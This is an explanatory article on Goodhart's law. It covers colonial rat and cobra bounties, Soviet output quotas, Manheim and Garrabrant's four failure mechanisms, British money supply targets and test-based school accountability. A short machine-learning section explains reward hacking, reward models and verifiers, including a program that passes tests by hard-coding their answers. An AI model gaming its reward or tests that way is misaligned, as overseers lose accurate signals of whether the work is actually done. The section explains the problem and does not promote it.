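# Goodhart's Law: How Proxy Objectives Fail in Public Policy, Engineering and Machine Learning

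## Proxies, true objectives and four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people use it for control or reward. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, and writers now apply it to schools, hospitals, engineering standards and machine learning. In each case, someone wants something that is hard to measure, the true objective, and so rewards or optimises a measurable stand-in, the proxy. For example, a school authority wants educated children and counts test marks, and a company wants a helpful chatbot and trains it to raise a numerical score. The proxy and the true objective usually move together at first, which is why people pick the proxy, but rewarding or optimising the proxy tends to weaken that relation.

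### The Hanoi rat bounty and its less reliable cousins

In 1902 the French colonial authorities in Hanoi paid residents for dead rats. Officials feared that bubonic plague would arrive from southern China by ship and rail, and researchers had recently identified rat fleas as its carrier. Rats lived without predators in the city's new sewers and were climbing the pipes into French houses. The historian Michael Vann discovered the episode by chance in 1995, when he requested a file on the destruction of animals in Hanoi from the colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that the file held about a hundred identical forms recording daily kills for two districts between April and July 1902. The counts soon rose from a few hundred a day to between 7,000 and 14,000. On Freakonomics, an American radio programme, Vann gave the peak as 20,114 rats on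 12 June. After that the numbers fell, and the last form recorded none.

The bounty went to anyone who handed in a rat's tail. Officials asked for tails because nobody at city hall wanted thousands of dead rats in the middle of town, Vann says in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018). After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails running around outside the city. Catchers had been cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Investigators then found farms in the suburban villages where people raised rats for the bounty, and a smuggling trade that brought more in from the rest of northern Vietnam.

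The officials used tails as a proxy for dead rats, dead rats as a proxy for a smaller rat population, and a smaller population as a proxy for less plague. Catchers who released tailless rats made tails an unreliable count of deaths. The farmers made deaths a poor measure of the population, because even those who killed all their rats removed none from the sewers. Both groups were gaming the bounty, which means raising the proxy in ways that did not serve the true objective.

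Vann's evidence for this is good but limited. The file held only numbers, and he pieced the rest together over years from other archives, memoirs and medical records. The order of events is also somewhat unclear from his interviews. On Freakonomics, he said the daily counts came from hired catchers who worked the sewers before the bounty began, but he told Franceschini that the sewer workers went on strike and the bounty followed almost at once. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 20,114 as a count of fraudulent tails. The forms also list kills, not living rats, so they don't show how much the bounty enlarged the population, if it did.

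A century later, the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, ran a similar scheme, paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail from 2007. This time a researcher was tracking the true objective, a smaller pig population. Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher at Auburn University, had estimated about 1,000 pigs at the start. A year and a half later, hunters had reported more kills than that, yet his tracking and trapping data showed the population growing. Some of the reported kill sites were implausible, and a local meat processor told Freakonomics that people had phoned asking for tails. But fraud was probably not the main reason the scheme failed. A drought had ended, and the post was giving hunters buckets of cafeteria waste to use as bait, which fed the pigs well. The programme cost about $125,000 over three years.

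Economists more often tell the story with cobras. In the usual version, a British official in Delhi offers a bounty for dead cobras and residents breed them to collect it. When the government cancels the scheme, the breeders release their stock, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001, but it is poorly documented. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, checked it in detail against newspapers and government files. The group found real bounties in Madras, Bombay and Bengal rather than Delhi, and no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

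The Friends of Snakes Society did find a long-running rumour that people bred snakes for rewards. Madras paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and for 425,057 in March 1873, then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper that September mentioned an allegation that people bred cobras for the money, but immediately added that the supply of wild snakes seemed limitless. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, without citing a case. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". He suggested that the rumour came from people collecting wild eggs and keeping them until they hatched, to see whether the young would earn the reward. The Friends of Snakes Society is not neutral, since it wants the term "cobra effect" retired, and missing records cannot prove that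 nobody ever bred a snake. Still, the Delhi case rests on an anecdote rather than on archival records like those for Hanoi.

In the story of the Soviet nail factory, planners set the quota by number and got tiny, useless nails, then switched to weight and got enormous ones. Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, traced the story to a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954, in which a manager shows off a single gigantic nail hanging from a crane, and to a 1957 *Newsweek* item that put the factory in a city on the Volga. They could not confirm that the factory existed, but they found a better documented case of a chemical equipment plant that avoided superior models because these were lighter and planners measured its output by weight.

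Official figures also support this. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) reproduces a 1955 speech by the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin. He complained that the metallurgy ministry had exceeded its 1954 plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons but had fallen short by 155,000 tons of special steel sections, 85,000 tons of rolled wire and 25,000 tons of wheels. Total tonnage was the proxy, and metal in the shapes that industry needed was the true objective. Some of the shortfall may have occurred because special sections are presumably harder to make, not because the ministry was rewarded for tonnage. Nutter and colleagues also quote the economist Alec Nove's warning that Soviet authorities used press criticism selectively, so a burst of complaints about a sector did not prove it was unusually bad. Nutter and colleagues thought the warning was mostly sound but too strong.

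### Goodhart, Campbell and the wording of the law

Goodhart wrote in 1975, with British monetary policy in mind, that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Two quantities that used to move together tend to stop doing so when a government manipulates one to control the other, even if nobody cheats.

In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing on the history of accountability, stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited him the next year in a paper on the auditing of British universities, and her wording became the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The rewording extended the law from economic statistics to any measure used as a target. It also dropped Goodhart's qualification that regularities only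 tend to collapse, which makes the claim stronger than most of the evidence supports.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile developed a related idea, now known as Campbell's law. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to corrupt the process it should monitor. Campbell thus expected people to distort the number and, in doing so, to damage what it was meant to measure. His own example was achievement testing in schools.

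Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first is mildly disputed. Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell probably has priority, because versions of his law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, also say that Campbell arguably has precedence. In a 1971 book, Jerome Ravetz had also described how people game goals, though he did not state a law. The difference in content between the two laws matters more than which came first. Campbell's law describes Hanoi rather well, while Goodhart's original sentence covers cases where no one is trying to fool anybody. A good account of proxy failure has to include both.

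### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "regulator" who steers a system that can be in many possible states. Each state s has a value to the regulator, G(s), which is the true objective. The regulator cannot act on G directly, so it relies on a proxy M(s) and admits only states where M(s) reaches some threshold c. Raising c makes the selection stricter. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relation between G and M caused by optimisation itself, and they describe four mechanisms that can produce one: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

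Regressional failure needs nothing more than measurement error. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, M = G + N. An item with a very high score probably has a high true value, but it was probably lucky too, so anyone who picks the top scorers picks luck along with quality. If G and N both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected true value of an item that scores m is

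E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(N)).

When the noise variance equals the variance in true values, the fraction is one half, and an item that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If the noise variance is only a quarter of the variance in true values, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the same score implies an expected true value of 2.4. Better measurement narrows the gap but cannot close it while any noise remains, so Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

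Regressional failure is also the mildest of the four. With equal variances, doubling an item's score from 3 to 6 doubles the expected shortfall from 1.5 to 3, but it also doubles the expected true value from 1.5 to 3. Selecting harder on such a proxy gives less than the scores suggest but still raises the expected true value, so in this model the regressional mechanism alone never makes the true objective fall. Noise with much fatter tails than the normal distribution can waste the gain when selection is severe, but as long as the noise is independent of the true value, the selected items are, on average, no worse than unselected ones. If the true objective drops below its starting level, another mechanism is involved.

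One possibility is extremal failure, in which selection pushes the system out of the range where anyone has observed the relation between proxy and goal. Sometimes the cause is a model that was too simple. Suppose that the true relation between the goal G and the proxy M is G = M − 0.01M³, and that an analyst has only seen values of M up to 2. The cubic term is tiny in that range, with G at 0.99 when M = 1 and 1.92 when M = 2, so a straight line fits well and implies that more is always better. But G peaks at about 3.85, when M is near 5.8, and is back to zero by M = 10. Going past the peak is overoptimisation, which can't be detected from the proxy alone because M keeps rising throughout.

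Extremal failure can also come from a real change of regime, where the analyst has the right relation for the observed range but a different one holds beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x up to some boundary a, and G = M + y above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The readings may predict storm damage well below that limit, but above it the same reading goes with more damage, and no amount of data from below the limit would reveal the change.

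Causal failure arises when the regulator acts on the system instead of choosing among the states it already has. A correlation can have several causes, and an intervention may preserve the wrong ones. For example, two school tests may correlate because both depend on a general test-taking skill, X, with each score equal to X plus its own unrelated error. If a teacher trains every pupil's test-taking skill to the maximum, only the errors still vary, and one score now predicts little about the other. The training may benefit the pupils, but further efforts to raise the same score achieve less. In the most direct case, the regulator manipulates the metric itself, as when a teacher alters grades and so sets M to any value she likes without changing G. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal failure can occur even when the regulator understands the system correctly. A planner may understand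 wind perfectly and still find that building many windmills in one place slows the wind there.

In adversarial failure, another agent with its own goals causes the damage. The regulator may create the problem by offering a reward, which in their notation changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M. The agent then looks for the easiest way to raise M, often through some cause that the regulator had treated as fixed. In Hanoi, officials treated the supply of rats as fixed, but farmers increased it by breeding them.

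No payment is necessary, though. Suppose that the regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is whatever else the metric picks up, and that an agent knows this. For example, an official who funds projects according to their forecast of new jobs will tend to fund those with inflated forecasts. A lobbyist can exploit this by proposing projects that have inflated forecasts and would also profit a client. Profit and inflated forecasts may be unrelated across all projects but still go together among the funded ones, in large part because the official selected projects by their forecasts.

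The adversarial category differs from the other three because it describes who applies the pressure. The agent still has to work through one of the other mechanisms, by exploiting noise, pushing into extremes or intervening on causes. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together. They also point out that neither Goodhart nor Campbell stated a formal law, so the scheme is a new set of distinctions, not an interpretation of what either man meant.

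### Terms from machine learning

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that how much these failures matter depends on how much optimisation power someone directs at the proxy. Machine learning applies a great deal, because the proxy is an explicit number and a training run may test millions of attempts against it.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that received higher rewards become more likely. The rule that chooses actions is called the policy. In a chess program, the policy turns a position into a move. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt, and the response it produces is the action. The reward is the proxy, and training favours whatever raises it, including behaviour the designer never thought of. Researchers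 call it reward hacking when the reward rises while performance on the true objective stalls or falls.

For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for a good response, and people cannot read and grade millions of them. Developers instead build a reward model. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a model to give each response a score r that fits those choices. Under the usual assumption, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent. Developers then use the reward model in place of human judges to train the policy. Because the reward model is estimated from limited data, it is subject to regressional error everywhere and to extremal error when the policy writes responses unlike any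 the judges compared.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a verifier instead, which is an automatic check that accepts or rejects a response. It may compare a final answer with a stored one, run a program against a suite of tests, or use another model as a judge. A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. If a suite tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that only prints the sorted versions of those three lists will pass. This kind of error is more dangerous than random errors of the same frequency, because it depends on a feature of the response that a policy can learn to produce.

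Best-of-n sampling optimises a proxy without further training. The developer draws n responses from a model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This is almost exactly the selection in Manheim and Garrabrant's set-up, so the earlier arithmetic applies. Suppose true quality and noise are independent normals, each with mean zero and variance one. The best of 16 responses then has an expected proxy score of about 2.5 and an expected true quality of about 1.25. With 100 responses, these rise to about 3.5 and 1.8, so drawing about six times as many responses raises expected true quality by roughly half a point.

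To compare methods, researchers commonly measure how hard each one has optimised by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from. If p(y) is the probability of response y under the trained policy and q(y) is its probability under the starting one, the divergence is the sum over all responses of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero only when the two policies are identical. If a model originally chose between two responses with equal probability and now picks one of them nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. If it always picks that one, the divergence is about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n when ties are negligible, which gives about 1.8 for 16 draws and 3.6 for 100. Two policies with the same divergence can differ completely in how well they serve the true objective, because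 the divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction.

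## Money supply targets in Britain, 1971 to 1986

Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he wrote his sentence about statistical regularities in 1975. The regularity he had in mind linked the amount of money people held to their incomes and to interest rates. British governments wanted lower inflation without a slump, and from 1976 they published targets for money supply growth as a proxy for this goal. The relation behind the targets had already failed once, after a banking reform in 1971, and it failed again in 1980, within months of the government basing its economic strategy on it.

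### Why money looked like a lever

People hold money because they need it for payments, but money in a current account earns little or no interest. They should therefore hold more of it when their incomes rise and less when other assets pay more. If that relation is stable, a central bank can slow the growth of money by raising interest rates, and can expect total spending to grow more slowly too. Output cannot grow faster than its usual pace for long, so slower growth in spending should eventually mean lower inflation.

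Economists disagreed about how strongly the money supply affected spending. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money* (1970), traced the dispute to how easily people replace money with other financial assets. If short-term bonds are nearly as good as money, people who run short of money sell a few bonds, interest rates rise slightly and spending hardly changes. If nothing is a close substitute, they also buy fewer goods. Goodhart and Crockett added that the assets people use as money had changed before and could change again.

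The Bank's economists then tried to measure the relation. Price, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1972), assumed that the amount of money people want, M*, depends on their income Y and an interest rate R:

M* = a₀ + a₁Y + a₂R.

The variables are logarithms, so a₁ is the percentage change in desired money when income rises by 1 per cent. Switching between assets takes effort, so people close only a fraction b of the gap between actual and desired money each quarter. That gives an equation that economists can fit to data:

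M(t) = b·a₀ + b·a₁·Y(t) + b·a₂·R(t) + (1 − b)·M(t−1).

For M3, a broad measure of money covering cash and all British residents' bank deposits, one version of the equation gave an income effect of 1.34 and a b of about 0.3. In that version, a rise of a tenth in long-term interest rates, say from 8 to 8.8 per cent, eventually reduced M3 by a little under 2 per cent. Price judged such equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy", but he warned that individuals adjusted slowly, so a sudden change in money growth would require sharp swings in interest rates.

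The evidence was weaker than his verdict suggests. Figures for M3 began only in 1963, so Price had just 28 quarters of data, most of them from years when the authorities limited bank lending directly. The estimated interest-rate effect also halved when he used a short-term rate instead of a long-term one.

### Competition and Credit Control

In September 1971 the Bank abolished its ceilings on lending in a reform called Competition and Credit Control, and intended to use interest rates instead. The big high-street banks also gave up their agreement to pay depositors a standard two percentage points below the Bank's own rate. In *Setting monetary objectives*, given at a conference in 1982, John Fforde, an adviser to the Bank's Governor, said the equations had encouraged this change because they implied that tolerable movements in interest rates would be enough to control money.

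Broad money then grew much faster than the equations predicted. In a 1974 sequel, also called *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted the equations to data up to the reform and used them to forecast each of the next ten quarters. He used the actual figures for income, interest rates and the previous quarter's money stock, which made the test fairly lenient. The M3 equation still forecast too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, a narrow total of cash and current accounts, only two errors were that large.

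Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent and M3 by about 75 per cent, while companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled. This difference suggests that competition between banks was the cause, because M3 includes the large interest-bearing deposits for which banks could now compete, and M1 does not. Some of the growth in M3 had little to do with spending. Banks were slow to change their overdraft rates, so companies could sometimes borrow on overdraft and deposit the money elsewhere in the banking system at a higher rate. This "round tripping" raised both loans and deposits, although Hacche thought it probably had no lasting effect on M3.

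Goodhart discussed the new system in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he presented at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, and called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The sentence that became his law was an aside, and he later found it odd that his reputation rested largely on a footnote. He wrote it before Britain published its first money target, so the law did not originate in the experience with targets, which later tested it.

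### The corset

In December 1973, with M3 growing at 28 per cent a year, the Bank of England returned to direct controls. The Supplementary Special Deposits scheme, known as the corset, limited the growth of each bank's interest-bearing deposits. A bank that exceeded the limit had to leave money at the Bank of England without interest. The required amount started at 5 per cent of a small excess and rose to 50 per cent of any excess beyond a higher threshold. At the top rate, a bank that paid 13 per cent on an extra £100 of deposits could lend only £50 of it, and would have to charge 26 per cent to break even.

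The Bank of England first kept the corset in place until February 1975. It brought the scheme back between November 1976 and August 1977, and again from June 1978 until June 1980. In *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), the Bank judged that the corset restrained large deposits but also pushed business into other channels. The best-measured channel was the "bill leak". Instead of lending to a company, a bank guaranteed the company's promise to pay, called a bill, and an investor outside the banking system bought it. The company got its money, and the investor held something almost as safe and easy to turn into cash as a bank deposit. But the transaction created no deposit, so it did not count towards the corset or M3.

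Bills held outside the banks rose from about £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980, then fell below £500 million after the corset ended. Banks also prepared for the corset when they expected it to return. Between July 1977 and June 1978, their interest-bearing deposits grew by 21 per cent, which would have raised the base for their future allowances if the Bank of England had not backdated it.

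Officials knew about the leak, and analysts added the bills back to calculate an "adjusted" money total. The Bank could have included bills in the controls, but it expected business to move into forms that were harder to measure, such as direct lending between companies. After Britain abolished exchange controls in October 1979, borrowers and depositors could also use banks abroad, which made the corset largely pointless.

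### Targets and outcomes

The Labour government published its first money supply target in July 1976, during a currency crisis. It then set yearly ranges for sterling M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currency. The Conservatives, elected in 1979, relied on the measure more heavily. Their Medium-Term Financial Strategy of March 1980 set a range of 7–11 per cent for 1980–81, falling by a point a year to 4–8 per cent in 1983–84, and they presented these falling targets as the way to bring inflation down.

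The table compares the target ranges listed in Hansard (1979), the record of Parliament, with growth rates calculated from a written answer in Hansard (1981). The comparison is approximate because these M3 figures include foreign-currency deposits and the target periods did not follow calendar years.

| Year | Growth of M3 (%) | Growth of GDP in cash terms (%) | M3 as % of GDP | Range for sterling M3 (%) |
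|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13 | 12 | 36 | none |
| 1972 | 28 | 11 | 41 | none |
| 1973 | 28 | 15 | 46 | none |
| 1974 | 13 | 14 | 45 | none |
| 1975 | 8 | 26 | 39 | none |
| 1976 | 11 | 19 | 36 | 9–13, to April 1977 |
| 1977 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 9–13, to April 1978 |
| 1978 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 8–12, to April 1979 |
| 1979 | 12 | 16 | 34 | 8–12, to October 1979 |
| 1980 | 18 | 17 | 34 | 7–11, to October 1980 |

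The government also had unpublished objectives in the early years. *The 1981 Budget*, a history of the period, lists an aim of 20 per cent for 1972–73, when the outcome was 27 per cent, and an aim of no more than 15 per cent for 1973–74, when the outcome was 25 per cent.

The 1980 overshoot mattered most because it came in the first year of the new strategy. Sterling M3 grew by more than 7 per cent in the three months after the corset ended, and it stayed above its target range through the summer and autumn. Yet the economy was in a steep recession and the pound was rising fast, signs that policy was already tight. The authorities cut interest rates from 17 per cent to 16 in July, 14 in November and 12 the following March. According to Fforde, enforcing the target would have risked severe and immediate damage to the economy.

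The government kept the target but gradually loosened it. In the 1981 Budget speech, printed in Hansard (1981), the Chancellor set a range of 6–10 per cent for the next 14 months and said that the previous year's "special factors" were unlikely to recur. Sterling M3 overshot again. The 1982 Budget raised the range to 8–12 per cent and applied it to three measures of money, according to the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1982). In 1985–86 the government let sterling M3 run well above its range. In 1986 it set a much higher range of 11–15 per cent, which was the last, and the 1987 Budget had no target for broad money.

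### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a general explanation of why equations like the Bank's can fail. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect, and their expectations depend on how the government behaves. An equation fitted to past data therefore reflects both people's preferences and the policy of the time. If the policy changes, people adapt, and the old coefficients may stop predicting what they do even if their preferences stay the same.

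Suppose firms produce 0.5 per cent more than normal for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected. For years inflation varies randomly around 2 per cent, so everyone expects 2 per cent. In the data, inflation of 6 per cent therefore goes with 2 per cent of extra output. A government may see this and decide to run inflation at 6 per cent permanently. But once firms expect 6 per cent, they are no longer surprised and the extra output disappears. An equation fitted to the earlier data would have the correct coefficient of 0.5, but it would wrongly treat expected inflation as fixed at 2 per cent.

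The same reasoning applies to the 1971 reform, although there the change came through the interest banks paid on deposits rather than through expectations. Suppose people hold 2 per cent less money for each percentage point by which market interest rates exceed the deposit rate. If the deposit rate is fixed, a one-point rise in market rates cuts money holdings by 2 per cent. If competing banks respond by raising deposit rates by three-quarters of a point, the gap widens by only a quarter of a point and money holdings fall by 0.5 per cent. An economist who relied on the first estimate would expect a fall four times as large as the actual one, even though depositors' preferences had not changed.

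Hacche added the missing deposit rate to the equation, using the rate on certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for large deposits. The rate had a clear effect, and the equation fitted better. But the estimated long-run effect of income on M3 also rose from about 0.5 to about 1, so the missing rate could not account for the entire failure.

Lucas's argument is more precise than Goodhart's because it explains why the relation breaks down and suggests a remedy, modelling how people will respond to the policy. It also doesn't imply that every relation must collapse, since a small change in policy may barely alter behaviour. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart thought that his version had caught on because it was simpler to state. He wrote that others then developed it into a serious proposition, and he cited a 2003 paper by Chrystal and Mizen on its origins and meaning.

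### Evasion, deregulation and inflation

Deregulation is a more likely cause of the first breakdown than evasion. The Bank trusted its equations enough to remove the lending ceilings, but it had estimated those equations mostly while the ceilings were in force. This is closer to the causal mechanism than to the adversarial one. Evasion explains little of the breakdown because M3 grew by 28 per cent in both 1972 and 1973, and the Bank announced the corset only two weeks before the end of 1973.

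Evasion mattered more in 1980, mainly because it stopped when the corset ended. Investors' holdings of bills then fell by about £2,200 million, or roughly 3.4 per cent of M3 at the end of 1979. Even if all of that money had returned to British bank deposits within the year, it would explain less than half of the gap between M3 growth of 18 per cent and the 11 per cent ceiling. Business returning from banks abroad may also have added to M3, though the Bank of England later found only slight evidence of this.

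Most of the remaining growth in M3 came from ordinary borrowing and saving that did not depend on anyone knowing M3 was a target. Companies had largely stopped issuing long-term bonds in the mid-1970s, because inflation made fixed rates too risky, and borrowed from banks instead. Companies kept borrowing during the recession, while the government's deficit widened and households saved more, often in bank deposits. Then the banks moved into mortgages, and their lending for house purchase rose from £2.5 billion to £4.7 billion between May 1980 and November 1981.

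The authorities also lowered M3 through a practice called overfunding. The government borrowed more from the public than it needed, which drained bank deposits. It then used the surplus, in effect, to finance lending that the banks would otherwise have funded with deposits. Fforde described overfunding as a way to counteract the effect of company borrowing on M3, and expected it eventually to raise questions about the government's relation to companies. Goodhart argues more generally in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who set a target have an incentive to show that they have met it.

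Some evidence also suggests that M3 was a better guide than its critics allowed. It stayed between 36 and 38 per cent of GDP from 1962 to 1971, surged to 46 per cent, and was back at 36 per cent by 1976. The ratio fell mostly because prices rose, with inflation above 20 per cent in 1975. A monetarist could reasonably argue that the surge in M3 had predicted this inflation and that M1, which grew by only about 5 per cent in 1973, had not. But oil prices had also jumped, and many wages rose automatically with prices, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much of the inflation came from money.

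In the 1980s sterling M3 was a poor guide to inflation. Retail price inflation fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to below 5 per cent in 1983, although sterling M3 had overshot its target range in the first two years of the strategy. The most likely reasons for the fall are high interest rates, a strong pound and the recession, and unemployment rose very rapidly over the period. Fforde argued that the targets still helped, because they signalled a break with the past and spared ministers from naming objectives for output and jobs. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to run the policy, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the targets. He also reported that many of his colleagues at the Bank had at some point favoured M1 as a replacement but soon lost enthusiasm for it.

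## Test scores as a measure of American schools

American states began rewarding and punishing schools for their test results in the 1990s, and Congress extended the practice to the whole country in 2001. The true objective was pupils' knowledge and skills, and the proxy was their score on a test that samples a small part of these. Teachers knew exactly what the state was counting, whereas most of the people whose borrowing and saving upset Britain's money targets paid no attention to M3. Teachers also controlled what happened in class, so they could raise scores by teaching better, coaching pupils for the test or cheating. Researchers have found evidence of all three.

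### What the tests rewarded

In the 1970s at least 29 states introduced tests of basic skills, which pupils typically had to pass to graduate from high school. The reforms of the 1990s put pressure on schools instead. According to Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, by 1999 13 states paid successful schools and 16 had the legal power to reconstitute failing ones, which usually means replacing the staff. Two years later 27 states had financial rewards or sanctions, and *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* reports that these states had 75 per cent of the US population.

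Test scores could have serious consequences for teachers and pupils. Kentucky promised teachers bonuses for rising scores and threatened weak schools with outside intervention, according to the newspaper Education Week (1998). Texas pupils had to pass the state test to graduate. California offered some teachers as much as $25,000 in merit pay, according to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER.

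The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made every state judge its schools mainly by the percentage of pupils who scored above a "proficient" mark in reading and mathematics. States chose their own tests and passing marks, but the percentage had to reach 100 by 2014. Each year's target also applied separately to ethnic groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. A school that kept missing its targets had to let pupils transfer, then offer tutoring, and could eventually be closed or taken over by the state.

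A school that missed its target could still satisfy the rules by cutting its share of pupils below the mark by a tenth in one year. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school with 100 pupils, of whom 50 are proficient, and a target of 75 per cent. It needs only five more proficient pupils, or two with California's allowance for statistical error. A few pupils just below the mark could therefore determine whether a school satisfied the rules.

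In 2015 the Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind. The new law limits sanctions mostly to the lowest-performing 5 per cent of schools and requires states to use other measures as well, but proficiency rates still count heavily.

### Why a strong reward can backfire

Opponents of tying teachers' pay to test scores argued that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this argument mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* and found that a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

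In a simple version, a teacher divides her time between tested skills, such as arithmetic, and untested ones, such as curiosity. The education authority sees only a test score, which equals her hours on tested skills plus random noise. It pays her a salary and a bonus of α per point. She does not mind risk, so the noise does not affect her choices. Without a bonus she spends 20 hours a week on each kind of teaching, because she takes some pride in her work. If she changes these hours by u and v, the cost to her is

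C = ½u² + ½v² + kuv,

where k, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two kinds of teaching compete. When k is zero, extra work on one does not make the other any harder. When k is close to 1, an extra hour on either makes both more tiring by almost the same amount.

The teacher chooses u and v to maximise αu − C. At the maximum, α = u + kv and 0 = v + ku, so

u = α/(1 − k²) and v = −kα/(1 − k²).

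Any bonus therefore increases tested teaching, and if the tasks compete at all, it reduces untested teaching.

Now suppose that an hour of tested teaching is worth b₁ to pupils and an hour of untested teaching is worth b₂. The bonus only moves money from the authority to the teacher, and the authority can adjust her salary to offset it. The best bonus is therefore the one that maximises b₁u + b₂v − C. Substituting for v turns this into (b₁ − kb₂)u − ½(1 − k²)u², which is highest when

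α = b₁ − kb₂.

The best bonus equals the value of tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching it displaces. Suppose k is one half and an hour of tested teaching is worth 6. The table shows what happens if an hour of untested teaching is worth the same or twice as much.

| Bonus | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Net gain if untested hours are worth 6 | Net gain if they are worth 12 |
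|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 | 6 | −6 |
| 6 | 28 | 16 | 0 | −24 |

If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, the best bonus is 3, and paying the full value of tested teaching is no better than paying no bonus. If untested teaching is worth twice as much as tested teaching, every bonus does harm. But scores rise with the bonus in both cases, so an authority that looked only at scores would always want to pay more.

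Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result applies when tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that the worker cares only about total hours and not how they are divided. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is best, even if the worker does not mind risk. Noisy measurement is a further reason to keep bonuses small when workers dislike risk.

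The model depends on teachers doing useful work without a bonus. If they would do very little, a fixed salary looks much worse. The two kinds of teaching may also help each other, since a class that reads well is easier to teach history. In that case k is negative, and the best bonus is larger than b₁. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tested and untested skills to different teachers, so that the two don't compete for one person's time. The model shows that strong rewards can do harm, but finding out whether they did in American schools takes evidence.

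### Learning, coaching and cheating

In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines an employer who tests applicants' vocabulary with a sample of 40 words. The test works well until someone teaches the applicants those 40 words beforehand. Their scores then rise, but the employer learns almost nothing from them about the applicants' vocabularies. Koretz calls this score inflation, an increase in scores without a matching increase in the knowledge the test is supposed to measure.

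Real learning should carry over to other tests and to life outside school. Coaching concentrates on details of one test, such as how to eliminate wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Teachers can also spend more time on the topics that usually appear on the test and less on others, which Koretz calls reallocation. Pupils learn the tested topics, but their scores overstate their knowledge of the subject if the neglected topics matter too. Cheating can raise scores without any learning.

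Researchers can tell these responses apart with different checks. If pupils retake the same kind of test under supervision, gains from cheating should disappear, but gains from coaching should remain. If they take a different test of the same subject with nothing at stake, most of the gains from coaching should disappear too. Checking whether the learning was useful takes longer, because researchers have to follow pupils into adulthood.

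### State tests against the national assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test that has no direct consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. A sample of pupils in each state takes it, and each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the whole test can cover more of the subject. Trained administrators give the test instead of the pupils' own teachers. To compare gains on different tests, researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of one standard deviation would move an average pupil above about 84 per cent of the original group.

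In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (RAND, 1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the gains on Kentucky's test, known as KIRIS, reflected real learning. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP. In mathematics, the KIRIS gains from 1992 to 1996 were roughly four times as large as those on NAEP.

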